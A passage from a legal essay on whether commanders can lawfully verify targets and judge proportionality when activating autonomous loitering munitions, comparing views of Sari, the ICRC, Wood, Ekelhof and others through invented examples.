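- whether there is a launcher in the box at all;
- which object the munition will attack, beyond a general rule for ranking several matches;
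- whether that object is a working launcher, a decoy, a lorry carrying drainpipes or the wreck of a launcher that another aircraft hit that morning;
- whether the intelligence staff want this particular launcher left alone so that they can listen to its radio;
- where the attack will take place, which could be an empty field, a petrol station or the brickworks wall;
- when it will happen during the ninety minutes;
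- from which direction the munition will dive, and so whether the wall will shelter the caretaker's house;
- who will be nearby, what harm to expect at that spot and whether it would be excessive.

The restricted target list is the easiest of these to overlook. It can protect one launcher and leave another of the same model open to attack, but the weapon's target profile for that model fits both. The list has no effect unless the staff know where the protected launcher is and keep the munition away from it.

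A general rule can close some of the other gaps. The staff could forbid attacks within a hundred metres of any house, and the munition would then not attack a launcher parked eighty metres from the caretaker's house. The family would be safer, but the launcher would still keep NATO's aircraft out of the valley.

The staff also have to judge how far to trust a match, which depends on what else is in the box as well as on the munition's test results. Suppose the box contains one launcher and 200 lorries, and the munition recognises the launcher nine times out of ten and mistakes any given lorry for a launcher one time in a hundred. If its errors are independent, and it passes over the vehicles in random order and attacks the first match, it will hit the launcher on about 39 per cent of flights and a lorry on about 60 per cent. With only ten lorries in the box, the same munition will hit the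 launcher on about 86 per cent of flights and a lorry on about 5 per cent.

These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. A match in the busy box is probably wrong, so it fails even Norway's "more likely than not" standard. A match in the quiet box is right about 94 per cent of the time. The munition, profile and threshold are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the number of lorries. To assess reliability, staff therefore also have to find out what else is in the area before launch.

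### When must verification end?

Lawyers disagree about whether all these open questions make the launch unlawful. In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) argued against critics of autonomous weapons that no rule requires a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians by itself. He wrote that the law requires people to use the weapon so that its effects are lawful, and that NATO's process already helps them do so.

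Roorda's argument depends on what he calls the central decision, the point after which nobody can influence the violence that follows. For a sniper, that point is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that its operators can reprogram in flight, it comes after launch, when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes at takeoff, even though the platform fires much later. Whoever makes the decision has to consider the present situation, how the weapon works, what could change before it strikes, how good the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If they are not satisfied, they should wait, cancel or tighten the plan, for example by shrinking the area, shortening the search or limiting the weapon to targets that don't resemble anything civilian nearby.

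This works well as a test of the decision to launch. An officer who asked Roorda's questions would not activate the munition over the box with 200 lorries, but might over the box with ten. Roorda also noticed that, paradoxically, commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a crude one because they find the sophisticated one harder to predict.

Roorda's argument works less well as a description of NATO's process. He distinguishes specific targets, which the staff have developed and validated, from members of an approved set that they have not yet developed. He writes that before an attack, the latter need more data, gathered through dynamic targeting, and the approval of someone with target engagement authority. His tank-hunting platform attacks undeveloped members of a set, but no one gathers more data or gives approval after it finds a tank, because he has moved the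 approval to the launch. That may be defensible, but it changes the process he relies on to keep people in control.

A similar gap appears in Cherry and Johnson's *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In 2020 the two American officers, who taught international law at the US Naval War College, applied the American targeting cycle to autonomous weapons. In Phase 1, the rules of engagement can limit a weapon's targets, range and time in the air. In Phase 3, the staff compare the autonomous weapon with every other available weapon. In Phase 4, the commander may approve its use against a "validated target" if reasonably convinced that the civilian harm will not be excessive.

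If the commander has validated a particular truck and assigned the weapon to it, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon definition that Cherry and Johnson quote. If the commander has validated only a category of target, the staff have no particular site for the collateral damage estimate that Cherry and Johnson expect in Phase 3. Their Phase 4 fits the easy case, in which people already know the weapon's target.

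In dynamic targeting, Cherry and Johnson write, whether a weapon may perform "any or all" of the steps depends on whether its makers designed it for the task and whether it has passed testing and certification. One of those steps is the target step, in which an officer approves the attack. Read literally, this could let a certified weapon attack without his approval. Cherry and Johnson probably do not intend this, because elsewhere they expect commanders or operators to keep the proportionality decision. They also propose a useful limit, which is that the law forbids using an autonomous weapon if one under human control would achieve the same effect with less civilian harm and no undue risk to friendly forces. At the brickworks, a jet with a small guided missile was 25 minutes away, so the staff would have to explain why they did not wait for it.

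The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a stricter position. It notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, but that these limits are loosening. As Sari reads the paper, the ICRC lets machines perform technical tasks but reserves judgements of lawfulness for people. Since nobody intervenes after activation, people must make those judgements beforehand, for every strike the weapon might carry out throughout the area and period of its use. They must be sure that whatever it selects will be a military objective when it strikes, allowing for foreseeable changes.

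Sari replies that this is impossible because there is no particular object to verify at activation, so the duty to verify continues until the weapon has found one. He also doubts that technical and legal tasks are so separate, since a weapon that gathers data and tests a match is already carrying out parts of a legal duty. He finds the ICRC's position inconsistent as well. The ICRC wants attackers to keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch of an attack and, where feasible, during it. But if an attack with a weapon that selects its own targets begins at activation, only the weapon can collect information after that point.

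Sari argues that the ICRC's rule, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. Some scholars accept that result, but the ICRC recommends banning only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricting the rest.

Sari may be overstating his point. A navy might know that the only ships in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, and send in a weapon that attacks ships for the next twenty minutes. The commander has not identified a particular ship, but he has good reason to believe that any ship the weapon finds there is a lawful target. Sari himself says that the ICRC's proposed limits on target type, area and duration would make an advance assessment realistic. On this reading, the ICRC's position is not a hidden ban, because it permits autonomous weapons in a narrow set of cases, though fewer than Sari wants.

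He could answer that predicting what a weapon will find is different from verifying what it has found, because a hospital ship might enter the area in the nineteenth minute. That is a fair reply, and it gets stronger as the search gets longer or the area busier. It seems decisive for the munition over the valley, because nobody at 14:30 could have verified what the munition might attack at 15:50.

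In Sari's view, a more accurate weapon could take over more of the work, because nothing in Article 57(2)(a)(i) reserves verification to people. In some circumstances he would allow a weapon to do all four parts, provided that it can verify targets well enough and that the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. For the ICRC, as Sari reads it, greater accuracy may make a weapon's behaviour easier to predict but never justifies leaving the legal judgement to the weapon.

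Sari's view still constrains commanders, because the article requires them to do "everything feasible". He accepts that if a person could verify the target more reliably than the machine, the duty requires that person's involvement, other things being equal, unless the delay would be too great a military disadvantage. If the munition could send its picture back, an officer could look at the truck for ten seconds, and the launcher would probably still be there. The munition in the example has no such link, so a human check is no longer feasible once it is in the air. But if the staff had a munition with a working link, or could wait for the jet, a human check was feasible when they chose the munition, and the duty already applied to them then.

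## Can a commander judge proportionality before the target is known?

Even if the munition over the valley never mistook a lorry for a launcher, the officer who activated it at 14:30 would not know whether it would attack in an empty field or beside the caretaker's house. Unlike the joint commander in the deliberate attack, he cannot weigh the risk to a particular family, and he cannot be sure that NATO's aircraft will still need the valley when the munition dives.

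### Why the judgement seems to need a target

Sari argues that nobody can assess the harm or the advantage without knowing what the target is, what it does, where it is and what surrounds it. More basically, he argues that the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on a specific military objective, so it does not come into play until somebody or something has chosen one. If people leave that choice to the weapon, it happens after activation, which he calls "the wrong legal moment" for the assessment.

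He applies the same reasoning to two related duties. Attackers must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and that choice depends on the site. Firing a small missile from the river side made sense only because of where the brickworks wall stood. If several targets would give a similar advantage, attackers must also choose the one that endangers civilians least. If the munition found one launcher in a field and another beside a petrol station, the officer could not have chosen between them at 14:30. The staff could, however, have programmed the munition to prefer the match farthest from any building.

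Amoroso (2025), in *The Legality of Autonomous Weapons Systems under International Humanitarian Law*, also ties the assessment to the circumstances of a particular attack, but concludes instead that people should keep the judgement and confine the weapon to situations where an early judgement will hold. He accepts autonomous weapons in cities only if people make the critical decisions during planning and a human commander remains responsible. He would consider letting a weapon find unplanned targets only in places such as deserts or the open sea, where civilians are absent or clearly separated from the targets. In an earlier book that Sari quotes, he accepted a proportionality calculation fixed at the planning stage only for weapons that cannot loiter and are used on deliberate missions.

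His permission to use the weapon in cities is narrower than it sounds, because the weapon has little left to select if people have already decided which truck to attack and in which yard.

If, as Sari claims, the proportionality rule does not apply until the weapon has chosen a target, an officer who activates a munition over a crowded market has not yet broken it. Sari denies that this excuses anyone, because those who plan the attack must still arrange for somebody or something to assess proportionality later. Other rules would apply at activation, including the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Even so, it would be odd if the main rule on incidental civilian harm did not bind the last person able to prevent that harm.

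### The case for judging the whole deployment

A commander can make a good case for judging proportionality once, before launch. The rule forbids launching an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, so the judgement is a forecast, and forecasts are always uncertain. Even the joint commander who approved the deliberate attack did not know whether a bus would pull up beside the launcher at three in the morning.

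The commander can also make the forecast easier by limiting what the munition may attack, where, and for how long. If it may attack only missile launchers along one stretch of desert road for the next twenty minutes, he has few possibilities to consider. Wood (2025) argues that the principle of distinction regulates the uses of weapons, not the weapons themselves. One could argue the same about proportionality and ask only whether this deployment is acceptable in this place and within these limits.

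The strongest argument for judging proportionality in advance is that the military advantage of a strike can depend on the wider attack. Destroying one launcher out of forty may achieve nothing if the other thirty-nine still keep NATO's aircraft out of the valley. The advantage comes from destroying most of them, so a commander who considers each launcher alone will underestimate the value of destroying it. Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have taken the position that military advantage refers to the advantage from an attack as a whole, and the US Department of Defense's law of war manual supports the same approach.

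The ICRC accepts this only if the attack "as a whole" is a finite event with defined limits and the strikes are related, for example because they all serve to destroy one composite target. The ICRC's example is loitering munitions sent against enemy radars as part of a larger air attack on the air-defence system. Without such a relationship, the commander has to consider the advantage of each strike separately. A ninety-minute operation against one network of launchers could meet these conditions, but a standing patrol that attacks any target that appears over several months probably could not.

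This concession is narrower than the commander needs. It lets him value each launcher in light of the whole operation, but not average the civilian harm across all the expected strikes. In the ICRC's example, he still assesses the proportionality of each one.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise as overly permissive and largely unhelpful a related Dutch view that commanders exercise meaningful human control over a weapon when they plan its use. Their criticism seems fair if "planning" means only approving a type of target, but less so if it means choosing an area that the staff have good reason to believe is empty of civilians.

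### When does an attack begin?

Much of this dispute is about what counts as an "attack". Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, but the definition does not settle when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins or whether several strikes make up one attack. According to Sari, Jonathan Kwik, whose 2024 book covers the lawful use of autonomous weapons, traces much of the disagreement about their legality to this gap. On the narrowest reading, every firing is a separate attack, which Kwik thinks would essentially rule out autonomous weapons. On the broadest, everything the weapon does after activation is a single attack.

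The ICRC takes a middle position. It treats each engagement of a person or object as a separate attack, but holds that each attack begins when the weapon is activated. It compares this with the law on landmines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply as soon as soldiers lay a mine, before anything sets it off.

Under this reading, people make the judgement. Sari objects that the ICRC bases this timing on the assumption that only humans may make legal assessments, and he argues that nothing in the law of targeting itself requires it. He also distinguishes mines from weapons such as the Harpy, because a Harpy searches for a target while a mine goes off only when something triggers it.

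The comparison with mines supports the ICRC's position on when proportionality is judged, but it also gives reason to doubt the quality of such early judgments. According to the ICRC, most states came to regard the rules on where and how to lay mines as insufficient for anti-personnel mines, and banned those mines altogether in 1997. If the people who laid them could not foresee the harm well enough, an officer who activates a weapon that searches for its own targets may not be able to either, unless he works within much tighter limits.

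### An invented example with forty launches

The figures in this example are invented. A force launches forty munitions against an enemy's mobile launchers. Each munition finds one launcher, recognises it correctly and destroys it unless something stops the attack. The staff know from experience that a launcher is in open country 80 per cent of the time, at the edge of a village 15 per cent of the time and beside a residential block 5 per cent of the time. They expect an attack to kill no civilians in open country, two at a village edge and twenty beside a block.

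Suppose also that two civilian deaths would be acceptable to destroy one launcher and twenty would be excessive. The law sets no such numbers, and real commanders would disagree about them.

The average is 0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.3 expected deaths per attack, which is below two, so a commander who looked only at the average would approve all forty launches. But he should expect about 32 of the attacks to be in open country, six at village edges and two beside residential blocks. Those two account for 40 of the 52 expected deaths, and both are excessive. If the sites are independent, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the forty attacks will be beside a block.

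Whether the deployment passes depends on what counts as an "attack". If the whole deployment is one attack, and the commander adds up both the harm and the advantage, he compares 52 deaths with forty launchers. Anyone who accepts two deaths per launcher would accept 80, so the deployment passes. It fails on the ICRC's reading, because the commander must make sure that every possible strike will be lawful, and he can foresee an unlawful one beside a block. The result on Sari's view depends on what happens after each munition has found its launcher. About 38 attacks may go ahead, but something has to stop the other two.

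A defender of the average could reply that ordinary attacks also carry small risks of terrible outcomes. The rule concerns expected harm, and a 5 per cent chance of twenty deaths is an expected loss of one. This is a good reply when nobody can find out more, as when a crew firing at a launcher in a field cannot know that a bus is about to come round the bend. But a camera could show before impact that a launcher is beside a residential block, so relying on the average in that case means treating as chance something that a person or a machine could check.

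The force also could not use the average to justify the two worst attacks if it could easily avoid them, because attackers must take feasible precautions to minimize civilian harm even when the expected harm is not excessive.

### What limits can replace

Suppose the staff draw the search areas to exclude every residential block. On average, two of the 40 munitions then find no target and the other 38 attack. Six of those attacks are at village edges, and each is expected to kill two people, for a total of twelve. The commander does not know where any launcher is, but every attack that could happen is now acceptable.

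A commander can therefore sometimes judge proportionality before the weapon finds a target. If even the most harmful possible attack would be acceptable, the commander does not need to know which attack will happen.

But this works only if the military advantage stays the same. A launcher that threatened an air operation at 14:30 may be worth very little at 15:50 if the aircraft have gone home, and two civilian deaths could then be excessive. The commander has to imagine the most harmful attack on the least valuable launcher, and near a village that attack will often be disproportionate. If he expects no harm to civilians or their property, the launcher's value no longer matters, because there is no harm to weigh against it. This may be the best argument for the ICRC's proposal to confine autonomous weapons to situations where civilians and civilian objects are absent.

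The exclusion also depends on the map being current. If displaced families have put up tents in a field since the staff drew the search areas, the munition may attack a launcher parked among the tents.

A collateral damage limit replaces less of the judgement. In NATO's process, the limit mainly determines who may approve an attack, though programmers could also use one to set when a weapon stops. A limit of two expected deaths per attack would protect the residents of the blocks, but a limit of two deaths on average would not, because the average is only 1.3. However, the per-attack limit requires an estimate for each site, which analysts cannot prepare until the site is known.

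The estimate would also have to include indirect harm. The ICRC counts all such harm that is foreseeable, including the consequences of damaging infrastructure that civilians depend on. A munition might correctly detect nobody within fifty metres of a launcher and still cut the power line to a clinic. Even if the estimate is accurate, meeting a limit on harm does not mean the launcher is still worth attacking.

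### Returning the judgement to a person

Sari sees three ways to make the remaining assessment after the weapon is activated. In the first, the weapon returns the decision to a person and sends them enough sensor information to make it. He expects this to slow the attack, and he calls it "operationally self-defeating" in the Lieber Institute version of his argument.

Sari's complaint seems too strong for parked launchers. Suppose each of the forty munitions sends a picture to an officer, who stops the attacks beside residential blocks, and one launcher in ten drives away while he decides. About 34 attacks would still go ahead, all of them acceptable. The complaint is much more convincing for incoming missiles, when a defender may have only seconds. Amoroso also accepts that detailed human oversight of each target would be too dangerous in missile defence.

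Besides a picture of the truck, the officer needs its location and the direction from which the munition will dive, so that he can tell whether a wall will shelter a house. He can then take into account information the munition lacks, such as whether NATO's aircraft still need the valley.

If the commander must approve each target, this solves the timing problem but gives up the weapon's autonomy. If he can only veto an attack, the weapon remains autonomous, but a jammed radio link could make his silence look like consent. The staff would have to program the weapon to break off the attack whenever it received no answer.

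The ICRC adds that an autonomous weapon's speed may be no excuse for the lack of human intervention if the force could feasibly have used a slower weapon and so reduced the harm to civilians.

### Leaving the judgement to the weapon

Sari's second option is to automate the assessment. Amoroso divides it into three steps and thinks only the first is fairly suitable for a machine. The first is to estimate the civilian harm, and armed forces already use software to calculate blast radius, fragment spread and damage to nearby buildings. The second is to value the military advantage, which depends on the target's importance, the phase of the war and the chance that the attack will succeed. The third is to decide whether the harm is excessive, which means comparing civilian lives with the destruction of a launcher.

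The usual legal standard for the third step is what a reasonable military commander would decide. Amoroso, citing Israel's Supreme Court, reads this standard as allowing a range of answers, some giving more weight to protecting civilians and others to military gain.

Programmers have no single right answer to copy, but the range lets them pick a cautious figure well inside it, such as one expected death per launcher. The weapon would then only have to estimate the deaths and compare the two numbers. A person would have made the value judgement in advance about launchers in general, so that judgement would be wrong whenever a particular launcher was worth less than usual. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a book chapter available from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that the military use of AI is already making the less precise parts of targeting law,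 including proportionality, more mechanical and objective.

William Boothby, who wrote *The Law of Targeting*, argues that if a weapon decides what to attack and no human could ensure compliance beforehand, the weapon must "of necessity" make the legal determinations (quoted in Sari). He reads the treaty's article on precautions as neutral about whether a human or a machine carries them out.

But this necessity arises only if the force decides to use the weapon. If neither a person nor the weapon can make the assessment properly, the force can choose not to use it. Boothby also doubted that machines could do what his legal argument would permit. According to Sari, he wrote in 2016 that autonomous attack decisions were unlikely to comply with the targeting rules for the foreseeable future, except in unusual places without civilians.

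The ICRC opposes delegating legal judgements to machines partly because of the treaty's wording. Some of the rules address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC considers these people accountable for deciding whether an attack is lawful. Sari cites Sadjad Soltanzadeh's stronger view that respect for legal norms is a duty that, as a matter of logic, nobody can hand over to a machine, however good its software.

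Sari replies that the treaty specifies who has the duty but not what tools they may use to fulfil it. He adds that the French text, "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque", is not confined to natural persons. He thinks the test is whether the machine meets the standard the law sets for people. His argument is about target verification, but the words about planning and deciding also introduce the proportionality duty in the same article.

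His reply works less well for proportionality. Engineers can test how often a munition recognises a launcher because they know which test vehicles are launchers, but they cannot test in the same way whether two deaths are excessive. Comparing the software's output with the judgements of a panel of experienced commanders would only show how often the two matched.

Marco Sassòli, another lawyer whom Sari cites, takes a position between these two. He writes that the rules address humans, but that planners may be far from the attack in time and place if they define its parameters and ensure the weapon has the information to apply them. A munition that stops at one expected death would then be carrying out a human judgement rather than making its own. This probably best describes any system that armed forces could build soon, and it means that the judgement can be no better than the parameters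 people set before activation.

Sari and the ICRC disagree less about present weapons than their arguments suggest, because Sari accepts that current systems cannot make the value judgements that proportionality requires. Their disagreement matters more for future weapons and for the wording of new rules. The June 2026 draft from the chair of the United Nations expert group calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari thinks this could mean either that a human must answer for the assessment or that a human must carry it out. He considers only the first meaning tenable.

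### Making the weapon abort

The third option avoids the weighing because programmers make the weapon break off whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects that the attack might harm. Sari considers this the least technically demanding option but expects it to severely limit the weapon's usefulness.

Suppose the munition in the invented example recognises 90 per cent of populated sites and never raises a false alarm in open country. Of forty attacks, it would on average cancel 7.2 and let 0.8 go ahead at populated sites, including 0.2 beside residential blocks. The table compares this with the other arrangements.

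| Arrangement | Attacks that go ahead | Attacks beside a block | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further check after activation | 40 | 2 | 52 |
| Search areas exclude all blocks | 38 | 0 | 12 |
| An officer checks each site, and one launcher in ten leaves first | 34.2 | 0 | 10.8 |
| The weapon aborts at 90 per cent of populated sites | 32.8 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

The abort rule leads to the fewest expected deaths, but it does not separate acceptable attacks from excessive ones. Of the 7.2 attacks it cancels, 5.4 are at village edges, where an attack would have been acceptable. It also lets through a small number of excessive attacks that an accurate map or an attentive officer would have prevented.

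The real burden on the force would be greater, because proportionality also covers damage to civilian property. Sari points out that a weapon that cannot assess proportionality would have to break off its attack for civilian objects as well as for people. A launcher in apparently open country might be safe from attack beside a barn or a parked car, and an enemy who knew the rule could put one there on purpose.

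Detection rates can also differ widely between types of site, even when the overall rate is 90 per cent. Suppose the munition recognises every village edge but only 60 per cent of residential blocks, perhaps because the residents are indoors. It still recognises 90 per cent of populated sites, but the 0.8 attacks it is expected to allow wrongly are now all beside blocks, and expected deaths rise from 5.2 to 16. Before relying on the rule, a commander would need to know which sites the munition misses as well as how many.

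The ICRC holds that technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. The staff could combine the abort rule with search areas that exclude the blocks. This would reduce the expected deaths to 1.2 if the map was right and the munition still recognised 90 per cent of village edges.

If the staff rely on the abort rule alone, the commander must still decide before activation whether he can accept the risk to civilians. With the original detection rates, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the forty munitions will attack beside a residential block, and the test results behind those rates may not hold in this valley. If a munition fails to detect a residential block, nobody will weigh the lives of the people in it before the attack.

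## What does the commander order, and who answers for the result?

In the deliberate attack, the commander ordered the squadron to hit one launcher, at the brickworks wall, at three in the morning. If the crew had hit a lorry on the main road instead, anyone could have seen the mistake by comparing the order with the wreck.

An order to activate the munition over the valley does not allow that comparison, because it gives only a description of the target, an area and a time limit. If the munition dives on a lorry carrying drainpipes, it may have stayed within all three, because the lorry was in the area before the deadline and matched the description closely enough. In that case nobody departed from the order, even though the commander did not want the result.

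One problem is that the commander approves a target described as "enemy air-defence launchers", but the munition uses a target profile that he may never have seen.

### What an activation order must contain

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives" as a way to keep people morally and legally responsible for autonomous weapons. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, lists the kinds of limits that people can set beforehand. Some are physical, such as a five-mile range that prevents a weapon from attacking a city fifty miles away. Others specify when and where the weapon may attack, which sensors must agree on a match, what level of confidence is required, and which markings rule a target out.

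For the munition over the valley, the order would need at least seven items.

| Item | In the valley | Who largely determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Target category | Enemy air-defence launchers with four tubes | The commander chooses the category; engineers turn it into a target profile |
| Area | The ten-kilometre box, without the clinic | Operations staff, working from the intelligence staff's map |
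| Duration | Ninety minutes from 14:30 | The commander, within the munition's endurance |
| Confidence threshold | How closely an object must match | Staff, from the settings that engineers provide |
| Priority rule | The match farthest from any building first | Staff, if programmers have built in such a rule |
| Abort conditions | People near the target, or a navigation fault | Programmers decide what the munition can detect; staff choose among the options |
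| Means of recall | None | The officials who bought a munition without a radio link |

A reusable weapon would also need a limit on the number of attacks. The order should state when it lapses, because the reasons for it may not last ninety minutes. Sari cites a 2021 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that left open how long an assessment made before activation stays valid, and whether anyone must keep it up to date.

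The confidence threshold determines how much risk to lorry drivers the force will accept in order to destroy a launcher, although it looks like the most technical item in the table. In the earlier example, the munition recognised a launcher nine times out of ten and mistook a given lorry for a launcher one time in a hundred. Suppose a stricter setting lowers these rates to seven in ten and one in two thousand, which are again invented figures. The munition still attacks the first match it finds.

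| Lorries in the box | Threshold | Hits the launcher | Hits a lorry | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Original | 39% | 60% | 1% |
| 200 | Stricter | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| 10 | Original | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| 10 | Stricter | 70% | 0.3% | 30% |

With the stricter setting, the munition spares most of the lorries in the busy box and also hits the launcher more often, because it is less likely to be used up on a lorry first. In the quiet box, it spares a few lorries but misses more launchers. Engineers can measure these error rates, but deciding which result the force should prefer is up to the commander, who can do so only if somebody tells him that the setting exists and how many lorries are in the box.

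### The people outside the chain of command

Several people in the right-hand column of the first table do not work for the joint commander. The engineers may be civilians at a foreign company and may have finished the target profile two years before the war.

The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* imagines an autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants, after which the public asks only whether the operator had control of it. The article also considers the roles of the designers, and of the campaign planner who brought the weapon into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places. Whoever decided what counted as "remote" may have influenced the six deaths more than the operator did.

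Weapons reviewers also work outside the operation. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Sari writes that French, Australian and Danish guidance all define a weapon system to include the equipment it needs to work, so the review should cover the munition's sensors and matching software as well as its warhead.

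However, reviewers judge a type of weapon and cannot know where an officer will launch it. They might approve the munition only for areas with little civilian traffic, but that condition is useful only if it reaches the person who draws the search box. If engineers later change the profile, the reviewers' findings may no longer describe the weapon the officer is using.

### The pilot who sees nothing

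Crews have long relied on other people's decisions. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who consulted more than fifty targeting practitioners, describes a routine case in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog that does not represent the organisation's position. An F-16 pilot has to drop satellite-guided bombs on a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the recommended weapons, the aim points, the weather forecast and a collateral damage estimate. The estimate is low if the crew follow the prescribed precautions.

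The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release them, the pilot presses the switch, and the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates. The pilot typically does not see the compound, and never gathers intelligence about it or carries out a legal analysis. If the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to ask for approval in flight.

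Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, argue that pressing a fire button when a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. The F-16 pilot might fail that test. Ekelhof notes that one could also argue the pilot passes, since the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target. She thinks both sides are wrong to focus on the pilot and should ask whether the armed force as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions.

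She answers that control is "distributed". Different people set the objectives, develop the target, estimate the damage, judge proportionality and choose the restrictions, often before anyone has picked a weapon. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) reports one Pentagon specialist's estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. At a United Nations meeting that year, Larry Lewis of the American research organisation CNA suggested that broader human involvement may be better than having a human decide the final engagement, according to Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018).

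Ekelhof is right that the person who releases a weapon may decide very little, and an argument against autonomous weapons is flawed if it assumes a pilot who sees everything. But she does not claim that spreading control is always safe. She warns that new technology could move responsibility to superiors or developers, or leave nobody accountable if forces adopt it carelessly.

### Does spread-out control survive without the last person?

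The F-16 pilot could do so little because analysts had already described the compound, specialists had estimated the damage an attack would cause around it, and a commander had approved the attack. If a machine had pressed the switch instead, the force would have lost little of what it knew about the compound.

Just as many people may have worked on the munition over the valley, but none of them has examined the truck it will hit. Adding more people who know only the category of target does not change that. The force has lost the final check, and the earlier checks no longer examine a particular target.

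The contributors' knowledge may also stay scattered among them. Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* divides control into awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon to the target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. He puts awareness first, and it includes knowledge of both the weapon and the situation. In the valley, an engineer knows the munition's error rate, and an intelligence analyst knows how many lorries are in the box. Only someone who has both numbers can see how likely the munition is to hit a lorry. Control spread across several people can work here only if someone collects this information before activation and has the authority to refuse.

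Wood offers the strongest defence of removing the last person in the chain. He uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that being in the policy loop is enough for human control. When he sets his office thermostat, he still controls the temperature even though the thermostat heats and cools the room without him. In the same way, he argues, an officer who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square, and sends a weapon that can do it, has extended his own will.

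This applies even to weapons with known faults. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A competent officer would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are indoors but tanks may still be out. Wood assumes the people involved act in good faith and understand the weapon, and he excludes weapons that learn during an operation.

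Wood has to answer a stricter account by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They say a system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of them. Wood rejects the first condition because no rule of international law requires a weapon to respond to reasons, and a thermostat does not respond to them either. His objection seems correct. The second condition is harder to meet in the valley, where the engineer and the analyst each understand half of the danger.

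Wood's idea of control is also very broad. He writes that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is using it criminally. By the same reasoning, an officer controls the munition whether he launches it over ten lorries or 200. Wood accepts that a controlled attack can still be unlawful, so his argument does more to identify who is responsible than to protect the lorry drivers.

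In her doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024) looked for where control weakens. She sorted the control mechanisms of the Dutch armed forces by layer (the technology, the people working with it and the institutions that govern both) and by whether they work before, during or after the use of a weapon. The Dutch forces had a mechanism in every layer at every stage, including the mission mandate, the rules of engagement, forward air control, damage assessment and a review after the mission.

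Verdiesen found that existing mechanisms can still limit the area, the duration and the use of weapons when the weapon is autonomous. This supports Wood's claim that people can exercise control in advance. Control is weaker while the weapon is operating, because operators may be unable to supervise a fast and complex system effectively and no independent body monitors what it does.

Verdiesen treats accountability as an obligation to explain one's actions to a forum, such as a court or an inquiry. The officer could explain why he activated the munition at 14:30, but not why it selected one lorry over another. The munition sends nothing back and destroys itself, so its sensor record is gone. An independent monitor could do nothing about this during the flight, but would have more effect before launch, for instance by insisting on a munition that transmits what it detects.

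### Who plans or decides upon an attack?

Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", whatever their rank. Switzerland at first accepted these duties only for commanders at battalion level and above, but later withdrew that reservation.

In the deliberate attack, the targeting staff planned and the joint commander decided. Ekelhof's pilot decided very little, though the phrase would cover a pilot who had to choose between targets in flight. Whether it covers someone depends on the decision that person actually makes. In the valley, it covers the commander who approved the launch, the staff who drew the box and chose the threshold, and the activating officer if he could still have said no. Any of them may hold delegated target engagement authority.

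The engineers are a borderline case. Someone who built the profile two years earlier for any customer was not planning this attack, but a technician who adjusted it that morning, knowing where the munition was going, arguably was. Sassòli's view that planners may be far from the attack in time and place would make it easier to count engineers as planners, but the treaty still refers to planning "an attack", and designing a product is a different activity.

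### The duty to cancel when nobody can

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I sets out a separate duty to cancel or suspend an attack, and this duty continues after planning ends. It applies if the target turns out to be mistaken or to have special protection, as hospitals do, or if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The text does not specify who bears the duty, but the United Kingdom declared on ratifying the treaty that it binds only those with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack.

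Suppose a patrol reports at 15:05 that a column of refugees is on the main road inside the search box. The danger is now apparent to the officer, but the munition has no link, so he cannot call it back. On the British reading, he does not breach the duty to cancel.

On its own, that reading would give forces a reason to buy weapons they cannot recall. The duty to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons largely removes that incentive, because it already applied when the staff picked a munition without a link. The officer must also do whatever he still can, such as warning the column.

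A weapon is not unlawful merely because nobody can recall it. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but it is in the air only briefly. Suppose there is a 0.2 per cent chance in any given minute that something happens in the box that would oblige a person to cancel the attack. The chance is 0.2 per cent over a one-minute flight, about 4 per cent over twenty minutes and about 16 per cent over ninety.

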